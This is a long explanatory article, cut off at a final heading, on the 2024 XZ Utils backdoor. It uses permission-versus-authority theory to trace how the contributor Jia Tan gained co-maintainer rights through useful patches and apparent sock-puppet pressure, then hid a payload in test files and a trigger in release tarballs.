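# The 2024 XZ Utils backdoor and how trust and contributed code gave one contributor authority beyond any granted permission

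## XZ Utils, the people who maintain it, and the difference between permission and authority

The XZ Utils backdoor was code hidden in two 2024 releases of XZ Utils, a data-compression package included in almost every Linux system. From October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful patches, and by the end of 2022 was its co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines through their remote-login server without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed slow logins on a test installation of Debian and traced them to the package. His public warning of 29 March 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, led distributions (organisations such as Debian or Fedora that build other people's software into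 an operating system) to withdraw both versions within days. Few machines outside pre-release testing had them by then. Nobody has publicly established who used the name Jia Tan.

### What the package does

XZ Utils compresses files and restores them exactly. Lasse Collin, with help from others, designed its .xz file format between 2005 and 2008 around a compression algorithm called LZMA. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox puts .xz files at about 70 per cent of the size of those made by gzip, the older standard tool. Large parts of the code are based on a development kit by Igor Pavlov, without which XZ Utils would not exist, according to the project's AUTHORS file.

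The package's two main parts are xz, a command that people type, and liblzma, a library of code that other programs load to compress or decompress data. When a program loads a library, the library's code enters the program's memory and runs with the same rights as the program. An ordinary Linux system does not separate that code from the program's own.

Linux systems include XZ Utils because a lot of their software is distributed in its compression format. Developers publish source code in .xz archives, and many builds of the Linux kernel are compressed in the same format. Debian also compresses its software packages with xz, so a Debian machine needs an xz decompressor to install updates. Fedora and Arch Linux have moved their packages to Zstandard, a newer format, but their systems still include liblzma, the XZ Utils library, because other programs load it.

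For most of its life, XZ Utils had one maintainer, the person who decides what enters a project and publishes its releases. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes a quiet project with a single maintainer since 2009 and around ten active members on its chat channel. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, reminded the project's mailing list in June 2022 that it was an "unpaid hobby project".

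### From a patch to a user's machine

Anyone can propose a change to XZ Utils without holding any rights over the project. A contributor can write a patch, a short text listing the lines to remove and the lines to add, and email it to the project's public mailing list. On GitHub, the code-hosting site where the project later did much of its work, a contributor can instead open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer may accept or refuse. Jia Tan emailed his first patch, which added a small settings file for text editors, to the mailing list.

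The maintainer reads the patch, may rework it, and commits it to the repository, the project's master copy of its source code. XZ Utils uses Git, which records every change with its date, its author and the person who entered it. Anyone can read that history. This review step is the one point between contributor and user where somebody can reasonably expect to read the change line by line and ask what it is for.

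Commit access is the right to change the repository directly. In XZ Utils, it let a co-maintainer add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). The project had already run for over a decade with a single maintainer, whose own changes had no second reader.

To make a release, the maintainer gives the current state of the repository a version number, packs the source files into an archive called a release tarball, signs the archive with a private cryptographic key and publishes it. Others can use the signature to confirm who made the archive and that nobody has altered it since, but not to tell whether its contents are safe. All the XZ Utils signatures were genuine, including those on the two backdoored releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. According to Collin's statement for Tukaani (2024), the project behind XZ Utils, Jia Tan created and signed the tarballs for those two releases, and any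 tarball with Collin's signature came from Collin.

In many older projects, the tarball contains files that the repository does not, for a legitimate reason. Before a program like XZ Utils can be compiled, a script called "configure" has to check what kind of machine it is running on and which tools are available. Developers generate this long script from a shorter description, using a set of tools and macro files, whose names end in ".m4". Maintainers put the generated script and the macro files in the tarball so that people who only want to build the program do not have to install the generating tools. They usually leave these files out of the repository because anyone with the tools can regenerate them.

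A tarball normally contains files that are not in the repository's public history. Przymus and Durieux call this a normal by-product of tooling that makes repackaging easier. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that an extra macro file in a tarball is not suspicious by itself, since many legitimate ones arrive the same way. GitHub's release pages also offer "source code" archives, which, as Freund noted, GitHub appears to generate directly from the repository. The same page can therefore offer two archives of the same version with different contents.

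The packager comes next, and works for a distribution rather than for the original project, which packagers call upstream. The packager fetches the tarball, can check its signature, adds any changes the distribution wants, and builds it into a package of ready-to-run programs. At this stage the packager mostly checks whether the software builds, whether its tests pass, and whether it breaks anything that depends on it. A packager can read everything that changed upstream since the last version, but the arrangement relies on upstream having already read those changes. Debian then puts the new package in a branch called unstable, moves it to one called testing if no serious problem turns up, and eventually includes it in a stable release. The unstable and testing stages exist so that faults appear on the machines of people who have agreed to put up with them.

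The last stage is the user's machine, which downloads the package, verifies that it came from the distribution, and installs it with administrative rights. The user sees this as a line in a list of updates.

After the maintainer publishes a release, most checks concern where the software came from and whether it works. The packager can confirm that the tarball came from upstream, and the machine installing the package confirms that it came from the distribution. Both checks work well against an outsider who tampers with files in transit, but they don't stop a maintainer from publishing something harmful, because every later step depends on the maintainer acting in good faith.

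### How a compression library ended up in the login server

SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to control a Linux machine remotely, by sending typed commands over an encrypted connection. A server program called sshd runs on the remote machine, where it waits for connections, checks each user's password or key, and opens a session. It starts with full administrative rights because it must be able to open a session for any user of the machine. Hostile code inside sshd can therefore give full control of the machine to someone who has not logged in.

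The sshd program comes from the OpenSSH project, whose code does not directly use liblzma, but some Linux distributions connected the two. Most distributions manage background programs with systemd, which starts each program and should receive a message once it is running. Przymus and Durieux explain that the preferred way to send this message is to call a function in the libsystemd library. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora patched sshd to make that call. Because libsystemd depended on liblzma for other work, the patch also loaded this compression library into the login server. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd, so it had no connection to liblzma on those systems.

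Neither Collin nor the OpenSSH developers had to agree to any of this, and nobody gave the maintainer of XZ Utils a right over login servers. Yet on millions of machines, code that the maintainer published would run inside the login server. How an attacker could use the library's presence there to control logins is a separate technical matter. We first need a way to describe a power that appears on no list of rights, and computer security had terms for it long before 2024.

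### Permission and authority

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing a file. Administrators set permissions, and audits usually list them. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro argued that permissions are the wrong thing to look at. A permission determines what a program may do to the things it can access directly. A program's authority, also called its effective authority, covers all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs.

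*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives a version of an example in which Alice may write to the file that lists a computer's accounts. Bob may not, but he may send messages to Alice, and she writes into the file any text he asks her to. Bob still has no permission to write there, but he has the authority to, without anyone breaking a rule or bypassing a security control. His authority comes from both Alice's behaviour and the arrangement of permissions, which lets Bob reach Alice and Alice reach the file.

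The same thing happens in offices. A clerk prepares the weekly list of payments, and the bank acts only on the director's signature. If the director signs without reading, the clerk can pay anyone any sum, despite having permission only to put the list on the director's desk. If the director starts reading each line, the clerk loses almost all of that authority, even though the clerk's permissions stay the same.

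Miller's thesis makes the comparison exact by treating access rights as sets. Let CP be the permissions that exist now, EP those that parties will eventually hold, and EA the authority they will eventually have. EA is what one wants to know, but in general nobody can compute it, because it depends on everything the programs involved will do. Miller therefore puts two upper limits on it. TA, the cruder one, uses only the map of who can reach whom and assumes that every party along the way will co-operate in the worst outcome. BA also takes account of how some of the parties are known to behave. The sets nest:

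CP ⊆ EP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

The entry "Bob can write the account file" is missing from CP, and also from EP if Alice never passes her own right on to Bob. It is in EA if Alice writes what Bob dictates. It is in TA whether she does or not, because a chain of permissions leads from Bob through Alice to the file. If an analyst has studied Alice's program and knows that it refuses all such requests, the entry is not in BA, so the analyst can approve an arrangement that TA alone would have ruled out. Miller calls an analysis that stops at permissions unsafe, because it can approve an arrangement that still lets Bob write to the file through Alice. An analysis by TA is safe, but it rejects many harmless arrangements.

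Later work made the distinction more precise. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) replaced Miller's informal definitions with formal ones for a small programming language. In *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, Murray and Lowe developed a technique to find all the effects a party can cause, because they argued that conventional methods find only the permissions it can acquire.

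These are theories about software. Miller's "Alice" is a user account or a running program, given a human name for convenience. His thesis treats an organisation of people as the outermost of four levels at which the same reasoning applies, so the reasoning can fairly be extended to maintainers and packagers, with some loss of precision. An analyst can read Alice's program but can only estimate what a busy volunteer will approve on a given evening, so any limit that depends on that approval is also an estimate.

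Miller also observes that permission is relative to a frame of reference while authority is not. The distinction matters for a Linux package because it passes through many hands. GitHub's settings show who may write to a repository, Debian's records show who may upload a package, and a user's machine lists who may administer it. Each list can be complete and correct for its own system without showing that a change made upstream will run with full rights on the user's machine.

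### Least privilege, read two ways

Saltzer and Schroeder also introduced the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean either permission or authority, and that the two readings differ enormously. The payments clerk has only the permissions the job requires, but badly violates the principle if "privilege" means authority.

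Ordinary software tends to fail on both readings. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all the rights of the person playing, so it could search that person's email and sell what it found.

A Unix user can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat". The command "cp" receives two file names as text. To open whatever files those names might mean, it needs access to every file the user can open. The command "cat", with its input and output redirected, receives two files that are already open and needs access only to those. The user gets the same result either way. A compression library's job is much more like that of "cat", since it takes in some bytes and returns others, and it rarely needs any information about the machine it runs on.

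Libraries do not get that treatment, though. Miller finds that all the parts of the spreadsheet program Excel share all its authority, so nothing would stop the code that calculates square roots from overwriting the user's spreadsheet. Likewise, liblzma has all the authority of any conventional program that loads it. In a file archiver, that includes access to the user's files, and in a patched sshd, administrative control of the machine.

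## How helpful patches and complaints won a share of control

For most of his first fourteen months on the project, Jia Tan needed Lasse Collin's approval to change XZ Utils. By the end of that period, Collin had made him co-maintainer. Many of the steps in between are public because the project used an open mailing list, xz-devel, and Git dates every change. Most of the dates below come from Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, which combines the two records.

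### Six months of ordinary patches

Someone opened the GitHub account JiaT75 on 26 January 2021, nine months before Jia Tan first wrote to the XZ Utils list. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research blog, counts more than 500 patches from the account from early 2022 onwards. The patches went to several projects, including oss-fuzz, Google's bug-finding service for open-source software. Anyone who looked up the name would have found an active programmer with a plausible history.

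Development of XZ Utils had stagnated by the time Tan joined, according to Przymus and Durieux, and the mailing list had gone quiet after a busy start to 2021. Tan's first patch, on 29 October, added a settings file for text editors. A month later he sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. Cox considers these early patches harmless even in retrospect. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit with Tan's email address in the author field. It made two functions in liblzma check for a missing input before using it.

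Tan also began to review other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judge that he did a reasonable job even when the code was fairly complicated. On 19 April he sent the mailing list a larger patch that would let programs write compression settings as ordinary text and read them back, which is convenient but not urgent. By then Collin had accepted four of his patches and thanked him in each commit message.

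### The complaints of April to June 2022

The first complaint came on 27 April, eight days after that patch. Someone signing as Jigar Kumar replied that Tan's efforts were good, but that with such slow releases users would wait years for the feature. Kumar added the next day that patches "spend years on this mailing list". Cox dates this second message to 22 April, but the headers Securelist reprints give 28 April.

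On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, politely asked whether XZ for Java, a separate version of the software that Collin also looked after, still had a maintainer. Ens had received no answer to a question he asked a week earlier, and he could see no change to the code in over a year. Collin replied the same day and apologised for his slowness. He wrote that Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future, at least with XZ Utils. Collin's own resources were too limited, so "something has to change in the long term".

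Kumar's messages then became harsher. On 27 May he complained that Tan's patch was over a month old and no closer to being merged. On 7 June, in a discussion Ens had started, he told Ens to expect no progress until there was a new maintainer. He said the current one had lost interest or no longer cared.

Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been "fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues" and also due to some other things. He said he had recently worked with Tan off the list and that perhaps Tan would have a bigger role, "we'll see". He also reminded readers that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project.

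On 14 June Kumar accused Collin of choking his own repository and asked why Collin should wait for the next major release, 5.4.0, before changing maintainer. A week later Ens responded to what Collin had disclosed about his health. He wrote that he was sorry, but that Collin needed to know his own limits and "the community desires more". He suggested that Collin hand over either the C version, which is XZ Utils, or the Java version, and look after the other. On 22 June Kumar asked Tan directly, "Why can't you commit this yourself?"

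As far as anyone on the list knew, Tan did not have commit access. Kumar had gone from complaining about a patch to asking about the one right that Tan lacked. Collin replied on 29 June that Tan had helped a lot off the list and was "practically a co-maintainer already". He wrote that some change in maintainership was already in progress, although things happened in small steps.

### The handover

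Tan gained a share of control in small steps over another six months. On 27 September he announced on the mailing list what version 5.4.0 would contain, when to expect it and which open issues he was tracking. On 28 October he joined the project's organisation on GitHub. Membership gave him no special access, but he needed it before he could receive any. On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both men, and the project's README file now named both as maintainers.

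On 30 December 2022 Tan merged a batch of commits into the repository himself. The first was a minor change that made Git ignore some temporary files left by a build tool, but it is the earliest public evidence that he had commit access. Collin may have granted it somewhat earlier.

Tan's authority had therefore grown well beyond his permissions. Like Bob in Miller's example, he worked through someone who had write access he lacked. He was also announcing release plans three months before the first record in the repository of him using any permission of his own.

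### Labour, complaints and a candidate

Tan's work met a need. Collin had a backlog of unanswered email, and every patch from a stranger added to it, since somebody had to read it. A contributor who also reviews other people's patches takes on some of that work. Przymus and Durieux counted 65 commits with a note of thanks between Tan's first accepted commit and the project's move to GitHub in December. The median for earlier years was 16, and the highest was 49. Not all of those thanks went to Tan, but the project was clearly busier after he began contributing.

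Much of what he did was also easy to accept. Measured by lines changed over his whole time on the project, he contributed most to documentation and translations. He used a grammar checker to find mistakes and worked through warnings from the build tools. Przymus and Durieux point out that such work takes less effort than writing code but still keeps a contributor regularly active. A tired maintainer also has little reason to check it closely, because correcting a spelling mistake in a manual can hardly break anything.

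Kumar and Ens contributed no such labour. Anyone can write to a public mailing list, and none of the six Kumar messages that Securelist reprints contains a bug report or any code. They made an ordinary delay look like neglect. Kumar treated a five-week wait for a convenience feature as proof that the maintainer should go, though such a wait is unremarkable in a project that one man runs in his spare time. Ens wrote on behalf of "the community", but Przymus and Durieux counted only 29 previously active users and eight new ones on the list in this period, so two people who kept complaining could easily pass for general opinion.

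Complaints about a maintainer won't change who runs a project unless someone else can do the job. Collin told the list that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer or giving the projects away entirely, but that this was not trivial. He said the person would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in this particular software. Few people have all of that for a compression library, and Tan had spent months showing that he did. Kumar and Ens didn't have to propose him, because in the published messages Collin was the first to mention Tan as someone who might take on more.

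### How much the pressure did

Early reports gave the complaints a major role. Duo's *Carefully Crafted Campaign Led to XZ Utils Backdoor*, published within days of the discovery, said some researchers saw the exchange as critical to the attack. It relied on an early timeline by the security researcher Evan Boehs, in which Tan sent his first XZ patch in April 2022, the complaints followed immediately, and Tan became a regular contributor several days later. In that timeline, the pressure seems to have won Tan his position. By Cox's dates, the first patch came almost six months before the first complaint, so Tan was already a regular contributor when Kumar appeared.

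Cox still thinks the campaign worked, since the complainers demanded a new maintainer and the project then got one. But Collin's reply of 19 May casts doubt on the idea that bullying won Tan the position. By then Collin had received two complaints from Kumar and one civil question from Ens, and he already wanted something to change and had Tan in mind.

Collin moved no closer to a handover after the first really hostile message. His "might" of 19 May became "perhaps" and "we'll see" on 8 June. By 29 June, after three more messages, he described the change as already in progress. He therefore went from considering a handover to deciding on one during the harshest two weeks of the campaign. But Tan was also working throughout those weeks, and Collin merged some of his commits on 10 and 14 June, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of the insults from the effect of the help.

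The slow handover also suggests that Collin did not act out of panic. If he had simply wanted the complaints to stop, he could have given Tan commit access in July. But Tan's first direct commits came six months after Kumar's last recorded complaint, and after Tan had helped to prepare a major release.

The complaints most likely hastened a decision Collin was already moving towards. Tan would probably still have become co-maintainer without them, perhaps some months later, but if Tan had not done useful work, Collin would have had nobody to appoint. Tan's work therefore mattered more than the complaints. It is also harder to guard against, since a project cannot sensibly treat good patches as a warning sign.

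That judgement could change, because the decisive conversations may have been private. Collin mentioned off-list work with Tan in all three of his replies, and Przymus and Durieux had no access to private messages or to the complete history of the project's chat channel. Collin's account would help most. He has been writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but his page at Tukaani still listed it as unfinished in August 2026, and he has declined to answer reporters until it is out. The Intercept asked Collin and Tan for comment in April 2024, and neither replied.

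### Whether Kumar and Ens existed

Most accounts treat Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens as sock puppets, false identities run by someone posing as independent people. This is an inference, since nobody has published a login record, payment record or confession that ties either name to Jia Tan.

The best-known evidence concerns their email addresses. Cox reports that the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. Breaches are so common that an address in general use for years tends to turn up in one. An address that appears nowhere else may have been created for a single purpose, but it may also belong to a careful person who keeps a separate address for mailing lists, which is not rare among programmers.

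Przymus and Durieux could have tested this point more widely, because they checked 62 addresses from the project's records against Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breached accounts. Their paper does not give the result. If a large share of the project's undoubted contributors also have addresses that appear in no breach, Krebs's observation is much weaker evidence.

Securelist adds that all three email addresses combine a name with digits at a free provider, and that Tan, Kumar and Ens make similar spelling and grammar mistakes. Millions of real addresses look like that, and Securelist gives no measurement of the language. The behaviour of the two complainers seems more telling. They arrived within a month of each other, moved from particular requests to the question of who should run the project, and supported each other in the same thread. In 2024, messages from addresses with the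 same pattern appeared in Debian's bug tracker, urging the adoption of the backdoored release.

Other facts count against this, or at least don't support it. Przymus and Durieux looked for direct links between the accounts and found none. Of the eight people who joined the list in 2022, six wrote only during that period, so it was not unusual for a newcomer to disappear soon after joining. Someone using the name Ens also wrote to the list again in March 2024, after timing the Java and C versions on a file of about 1.2 gigabytes. A real user of XZ for Java might do that, but so might someone maintaining a false identity.

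Securelist allows that Kumar and Ens may have been real people who happened to complain at a convenient moment. In that version, Tan earned his position honestly and a small team manipulated him in early 2024. BTW Media, in an overview of the affair, likewise warns that the public timeline does not prove that one person or organisation ran all the identities. The sock-puppet explanation is still more probable, mainly because the complainers asked for exactly what the attack later needed. But that reasoning relies on hindsight. In June 2022 Collin saw two impatient users, which is common for maintainers of popular software.

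### Who used the name Jia Tan

The name is little help in identifying Tan. One commit gives it as "Jia Cheong Tan", which Securelist takes to suggest a person from Singapore or Malaysia. The only public sign of a location is an internet address in Singapore that Tan may have used to join the project's chat on 29 March 2024, but that address belongs to a commercial VPN, a service that hides its customers' locations.

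Investigators have therefore examined the timestamps on Tan's commits. Git records when the author wrote each commit and when someone entered it into the repository. Each timestamp includes a time zone, normally taken from the computer's settings. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the zones on all the commits with Tan as author. He found 676 at eight hours ahead of Universal Time (UTC), which fits China, Singapore and the Philippines, among other places. Another 14 were two hours ahead in winter or three hours ahead in summer.

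Colomar, a Linux developer, took the 14 commits as signs of visits to an intelligence agency and suggested Israel. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because Finland, where Collin lives, keeps the same winter and summer time as Israel, as do Greece, Ukraine and several other countries. Joey Hess, another developer, replied that Collin had entered many of those commits himself, and that his computer could have stamped them with his own time zone while processing Tan's emailed patches. Colomar agreed that this might explain some of them.

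It does not explain four commits that Tan entered himself between 29 February and 5 March 2024, with the clock set two hours ahead of UTC. On 4 March he entered commits at 16:34, 17:23 and 17:54 UTC. The first and last carry the East Asian time zone, and the middle one carries the UTC+2 zone. He could not have travelled from East Asia to the eastern Mediterranean and back in those 80 minutes. He could have used two computers, briefly forgotten to disguise the clock, or shared the account with somebody else. A moderator of the list on which Colomar posted objected more basically that anyone can fake a time zone, so none of these settings reliably shows where Tan was.

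Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, the guide to a software tool that looks for such anomalies, shows how easily they mislead. The tool found two time zone changes in Tan's commits that were too fast for any flight. But its first pass also flagged Collin, who had 36 time zone changes to Tan's 14, and another contributor, Jonathan Nieder. The guide treats both flags as false alarms. A maintainer who had run the tool in 2023 would not have had the hindsight to tell which of the three to suspect.

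The hours of work are equally ambiguous. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) reads the commits as a working day that begins at noon UTC, which would be 8 a.m. for somebody four hours behind UTC, on the American side of the Atlantic. But noon UTC is also 8 p.m. in Singapore, when a volunteer with a day job might sit down to write code. Tan's commits could therefore reflect a hobbyist's evenings if their time zone is genuine, or office hours somewhere else if it is false.

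A researcher at the security company Huntress plotted the times of Tan's commits and found that the malicious ones, on 23 to 26 February and 8 and 9 March 2024, fell outside his usual hours. Securelist offers three explanations: a second person used the account, Tan was in a hurry, or a team ran the account and part of that team needed to work without interruption. Hackaday also suspects more than one developer was involved. Nothing published so far rules out a single person working late.

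There has been one public claim of responsibility. King, in *Chinese Government official's son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies*, reported on chat messages from a man in a Chinese hacking group. He wrote that he had led the operation, with one partner running the GitHub account and another writing the backdoor. His messages date from about two days after Freund's warning, and the ones King quotes add no technical detail to what was already public. King cites separate evidence for the man's family connections but none for his part in the attack. His boast to other hackers is weak evidence, because the backdoor was already being widely discussed.

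Many observers suspect a government, because few private criminals would spend more than two years on unpaid maintenance before seeing any return. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not identify a particular country. By late 2026, nobody had publicly identified the person or people behind the name. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the affair last updated that July, argues that nobody may ever do so.

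## What rights the new co-maintainer held and how they were used

Tan's rights and positions were spread over several services, and the last was still pending when Freund published his warning. The dates in the table come mostly from Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Some need correcting from the review notes that Collin published for Tukaani in 2024, after reviewing Tan's commits and releases.

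| Date | Right or position | Who granted it | Why a real maintainer needs it | Did the attack use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation | Probably Collin | GitHub requires it before maintainer access | Only as a step towards later rights |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the bug-report address | Collin | To answer reports when the other maintainer is busy | No known use |
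| By 30 December 2022 | Commit access | Collin | To enter fixes without waiting for someone else | Yes, to store the hidden program in the repository |
| From March 2023 | Signing release tags, then building and signing tarballs | Collin | To publish new versions | Yes, and it could not have worked without this |
| 20 March 2023 | Primary contact for OSS-Fuzz | Tan asked, Collin approved | To receive crash reports | Indirectly, by easing a later change of settings |
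| 19 January 2024 | Control of the XZ Utils website | Tan moved it, with Collin's help | To keep pages and downloads current | Not needed |
| 20 March 2024 | Listing as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's xz code | Collin proposed it, but it never took effect | To receive questions and patches | No |

### What Collin handed over and what he kept

Cox writes that Tan built his first release, 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023. Collin's notes show that Tan signed only the tag for that version, the Git label marking the state of the repository that became the release. Collin built and signed the tarballs himself, as he did for 5.2.11, an update to an older series. Tan first made his own tarballs for 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. Unlike a tag, a tarball can contain files that are missing from the public history, so the right to build and sign tarballs was the more dangerous one, and Tan gained it slightly later than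 most accounts say.

Sources also disagree about who owned the project's GitHub organisation. Unlike an ordinary member, an owner can add and remove other people. Przymus and Durieux write that Tan created both the organisation and the repository on 12 December 2022 and so gained ownership of them. But Ecosyste.ms' *XZ Utils*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the repository to 18 October, and Cox's timeline has Tan joining the organisation ten days after that. Unless somebody first created the repository elsewhere and moved it, Collin is more likely than Tan to have founded the organisation.

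Tan made himself easier to reach than Collin. Przymus and Durieux found that he replaced Collin's email address with his own in the GitHub form for reporting problems, and did so again when the website moved. He announced the move on the Tukaani mailing list in January 2024 and promised that the old links would redirect to the new ones. Collin must have helped with this, because only he controlled the main site.

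According to Collin's statement for Tukaani, Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, including the one subdomain that pointed there, and never to the project's main site or the Git repositories on Collin's own server. On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024) replied to Freund's warning and advised against trusting even older tarballs from the project, because the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered them. But Collin and Tan each signed their own releases, and Tan could not produce Collin's signature. Collin later checked the tarballs Tan had made before the attack, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious in them.

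### How the two maintainers worked

Commit access allowed Tan to change the repository without approval, but Collin's notes describe Tan usually asking first. One change from January 2023 waited on a separate branch until Collin gave permission to merge it. In May 2023, however, an error reached the main branch because Collin commented in the chat slightly too late, and a second commit had to undo it. Collin still considers some additions to the library's programming interface useless, but wrote that Tan "kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in". Collin never reviewed anything in the directory that holds the project's GitHub settings.

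Collin did look at releases, and before 5.4.5 became official he noticed that its tarballs recorded the wrong owner and access settings for the files inside. The simplest explanation was that Tan had run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own version, though Tan would not admit it. Collin compared the contents with a tarball he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 should have revealed the altered macro file, but he might still have dismissed the difference, since such files can also differ simply because two people have different versions of the build tools.

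Tan also influenced how outsiders reported security flaws. In March 2024 he shortened the project's reporting instructions, which Collin thought reasonable. Collin would have preferred a limit of 21 to 30 days before public disclosure, but Tan wanted to keep 90. Anyone who found the backdoor and wrote to the project's address would have alerted Tan. Freund avoided that by not reporting the problem upstream, because upstream seemed to be involved.

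### The two changes at OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz runs open-source programs on large numbers of malformed inputs and reports the crashes to each project's contact. On 20 March 2023, Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to replace Collin's address with his own as the primary contact for XZ Utils. The request was sensible, since Tan was taking over much of the daily work. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), Collin approved it by hand and confirmed that Tan was a co-maintainer.

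The second change came on 7 July 2023, when Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build XZ Utils with ifunc switched off because ifunc did not work with address sanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors while a program runs. Ifunc lets a library carry several versions of the same function and choose one when a program starts. XZ Utils had begun to use it two weeks earlier, with patches from a newcomer called Hans Jansen that Collin reworked and Tan merged. The backdoor later used ifunc to get control early.

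The explanation was believable because developers already knew that ifunc was fragile and could clash with this tool, and projects often switch off an option that interferes with testing. Tan was also entitled to make the request. A script at OSS-Fuzz labels a pull request "ready to merge" if its author has previously contributed to the project concerned and is one of its listed contacts. Tan was a listed contact because of the March change. The script applied the label, and the request was soon merged. Jonathan Metzman, a security engineer at Google, later explained that developers decide for themselves which parts of their projects the service tests.

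Lins and colleagues believe the change helped the backdoor escape detection. A poster on Openwall's security mailing list (2024) likewise suspects that the weaknesses of ifunc were a "convenient excuse". But OSS-Fuzz would probably have missed the backdoor anyway, because it builds XZ Utils from the repository, which never contained the code that activated the backdoor. Freund also found that the hidden script acted only during package builds for Debian or for distributions that use RPM, such as Fedora and Red Hat.

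A more plausible benefit for the attacker is that the change prevented repeated ifunc failures that might have persuaded Collin to drop the feature. This is still a guess, and a well-meaning maintainer could have made the same request. Tan's January 2024 release announcement lists two new OSS-Fuzz tests for XZ Utils, which is evidence against a general effort to keep the service away from the code.

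### What Przymus and Durieux counted

Przymus and Durieux made the fullest count of Tan's activity. Their data cover 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events such as comments and pull requests, and 307 mailing list messages. They used a program to sort more than 91,000 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations. They labelled the emails, code reviews and discussions by hand, developing categories as they went because no scheme existed for an attack like this.

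One analysis divides the affair into five phases. They begin, in order, with Tan's first patch, his first accepted commit, the move to GitHub in December 2022, the ifunc patches of 22 June 2023, and the first malicious commit on 22 January 2024. Tan worked among real people for most of this time. Of the 24 developers active on GitHub in the fourth phase, 19 had accounts from before 2021 with credible histories.

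Tan's work changed along with his position. In 2022 he mainly contributed code, and in 2023 he did most of the maintenance, including translations, the build system and the automated tests that run on each change. He also handled announcements and answered more questions on GitHub than Collin did. He still wrote substantial code in 2023, according to Collin's notes, including a series of new command-line options in July. His coding picked up again in early 2024.

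The study lists Tan's involvement as 2.6 years, but its start and end dates, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are about 2.4 years apart.

Its count of eight malicious commits is better supported, because Collin also says he would have had to drop eight commits to purge the malicious files from the repository. The eight seem to exclude one piece of sabotage, a stray full stop in a build file that prevented the build from detecting Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access. Collin repaired that line separately.

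Counts by author are less reliable. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two maintainers from January 2022 to June 2024 and calls Tan's changes anomalous. Tan changed an average of about 132 lines each time he edited a file, and Collin changed 47. But the standard deviation for Tan was 492 lines, so a few very large changes could account for much of the gap. The names on the commits also don't always show who did the work. Collin wrote almost all of a new filter for RISC-V processors that one of Tan's commits added, and Tan once put a commit in Collin's name by agreement because Collin had done a good part of it.

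### Which part needed which right

Przymus and Durieux also write that Tan's write permission does not appear to have been exploited in the attack, and that he did not push malicious code. Taken literally, this contradicts their own count of eight malicious commits. It also conflicts with Freund's finding that most of the exploit was disguised in two test files in the repository. Tan had added those files on 23 February 2024.

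Treating the backdoor as two parts resolves the conflict. The test files held the payload, the hidden program. The macro file build-to-host.m4 held the trigger, which made the build process unpack the payload, and Tan put the altered version of that file only in the release tarballs. Collin confirmed in his statement that the test files are harmless without the trigger and that the trigger was never in Git. Building version 5.6.0 from the repository therefore produced a library without the backdoor, while building from Tan's tarball could produce one with it.

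Tan used commit access to add the payload and control of releases to add the trigger. Only control of releases was essential, because with commit access alone he would have had to put the trigger in the public history, where Collin or anyone else could read it. He could have put both parts in the tarball without commit access, but anyone comparing the tarball with the repository might have noticed two test files that were missing from the repository, while an extra macro file would not have stood out.

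The test files looked ordinary in the repository because a compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing. Freund noted that no test in 5.6.0 used them. Collin, however, wrote in his notes that the project's test script picks up files in that folder by name pattern, so adding a file is enough to make the script try to decompress it.

Commit access also let Tan work quickly. After the backdoor caused errors on testers' machines, he replaced both files on 9 March and published 5.6.1 the same day. Collin's comments sometimes gave him a pretext for changes. In January Collin mentioned the dictionary size, a compression setting, which by Collin's account gave Tan "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code".

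Przymus and Durieux are right in the narrower sense that Tan did not use his write permission to rewrite the project's history. Collin found no sign of forced changes to the main branches on GitHub. Rewriting the history would also have been risky, because Collin had a separate copy on a server that Tan could not reach.

### The proposed role in the Linux kernel

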